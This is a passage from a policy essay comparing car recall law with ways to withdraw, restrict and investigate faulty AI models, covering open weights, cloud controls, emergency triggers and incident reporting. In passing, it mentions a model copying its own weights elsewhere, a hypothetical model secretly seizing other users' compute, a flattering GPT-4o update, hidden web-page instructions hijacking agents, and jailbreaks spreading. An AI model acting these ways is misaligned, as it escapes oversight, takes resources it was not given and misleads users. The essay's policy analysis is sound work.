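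The developer of a downloadable model can delete its own download page, ask other websites to remove their copies and release a safer version. Careful businesses will probably switch, but people who want the dangerous ability have no reason to, and they can share the old files or train the safeguards out of the new ones. A carmaker can write to the registered owner of each recalled car, but nobody keeps a register of downloads that would let a developer do the same.

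Cloud companies have some control over how AI models are used, since most large-scale use runs on their computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, and that police have a direct line for reporting misuse. These measures might stop a large criminal service, but they would do little about someone running a smaller model on their own machine. A cloud company also could not always tell which model a customer was running without inspecting private work.

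An Article 93 recall of an open-weight model could therefore stop its official distribution but not its use. The same is true of a closed model once a thief, or the model itself, has copied the weights to another computer. For these models, the most important decisions are whether to release the weights and how well to guard them, and a company has to make both before it knows about the fault.

### Proposals for emergencies and investigations

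O'Brien, Ee and Williams wanted each company to decide in advance what would trigger a restriction and who could order it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit shuts out most customers once more than 3% of answers draw complaints, and the security team then shuts the model down completely without waking the chief executive. They also mention the cord on Toyota's assembly lines that lets any worker stop production.

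Giving junior staff this power makes sense when a failure spreads quickly. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But a false alarm could cut off a hospital or an emergency service, so the scenario keeps some essential customers connected at first.

The harder problem they raise is competition, because a company that withdraws a model loses customers to rivals whose models may have the same fault. They suggest that developers could pool the losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also argues for restrictions after release and stresses that these restrictions depend on thresholds and continuous logging.

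Later work has dealt more with reporting and investigation. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose that developers keep logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and give them to investigators on request. With these records, an investigator could tell whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or followed malicious ones hidden in a web page. The company would need to retrain the model in the first case, but in the second it might only need to restrict what the agent reads. Signatories to the EU's code, also from 2025, must keep some of the same evidence for at least five years.

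None of this creates an AI equivalent of the NTSB. The EU can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but they work for the body that may fine the company. A separate investigator with no power to punish might get franker answers. It would still depend on companies for most of its evidence, as the NTSB did with Uber.

### How far does the comparison with cars hold?

A robotaxi has defined operating conditions, so California could ban Waymo from freeways without restricting the rest of its service. A general-purpose model will attempt almost any request. The nearest equivalent to a freeway ban is turning off a tool, such as internet access, because outsiders can check that it is off. Banning a subject is much less precise, because a request to find a flaw in a program can be worded identically whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief.

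Taking a chatbot offline is easier than stopping a robotaxi, which can block an ambulance if it stops on a flooded street. This advantage shrinks as more people depend on the model, and it largely disappears for agents that are halfway through a task.

Harm from cars is much easier to see than harm from AI models. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report. Someone whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged may not recognize the harm, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. Developers have logs of conversations, which can be as revealing as a robotaxi's recordings. But developers delete some logs for privacy, and a conversation rarely shows what the user did next.

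American law has no defect test for AI models like the one for cars. The closest equivalent in the EU's AI Act is that the Commission must have a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level before it can request measures to reduce that risk. This test suits threats to a whole society better than a fault that seriously harms a few people. The flattering GPT-4o update might have met it, since the Code of Practice mentions risks to public mental health. But the Commission would have had to evaluate the model first, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

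The comparison works best for models under central control. OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT much as Waymo can update its fleet, and both can do it faster than Tesla, whose customers own their cars. An open-weight model is under less central control than any car on the road.

Engineers can also repeat a model's failures more exactly than a car's. They can send the same words to the same weights thousands of times, whereas a simulation only approximates a wet street. A model may answer differently each time, so they measure how often it fails. The larger difference is that people deliberately look for ways to make a model fail, while school bus drivers don't try to make a Waymo misread their buses. Once someone publishes a successful jailbreak, a one-in-a-million failure can become routine by the next day. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore much weaker evidence of safety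 for a model than for a car.

### Should lawmakers copy the vehicle rules?

The case for copying car recall rules starts with the recall report. When OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users, it chose what to disclose. A carmaker would have had to file a dated account of the defect and the remedy, with penalties for lying. A similar duty could cover every AI developer, which would reduce the disadvantage to the first company that admits a fault. It also need not deprive users of a useful product, since most recalled cars stay in use.

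A rule like the 1975 one on truck wheels, under which NHTSA doesn't have to find the engineering cause, would also help. Developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, so a law that required the cause to be found would let many faults continue.

One objection is that vehicle law is too slow. NHTSA needed about six months for its air bag order even in a one-sided case, and its inquiry into the Autopilot remedy was still open after more than a year and a half. In that time, an AI company may have replaced its model several times. Under vehicle law, regulators also tend to wait for failures to accumulate. That is tolerable when each failure injures a few people at most, but not if the first serious one could help someone start an epidemic. Approval before release or an emergency power like the EU's suits such dangers better than a recall does.

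Publishing reports of flaws is also riskier for AI models than for self-driving cars. A criminal gains little from reading how a Waymo enters a closed lane, but a public report on a jailbreak could teach people to use it while other companies' models were still vulnerable. Computer security has a workable solution, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend for AI. Whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately, gives them time to fix it and then publishes it. SB 53 instead exempts incident reports from California's public records law. This protects the details of an attack, but it also keeps the public from comparing a company's account with what happened later, which anyone can do with Waymo's recall reports.
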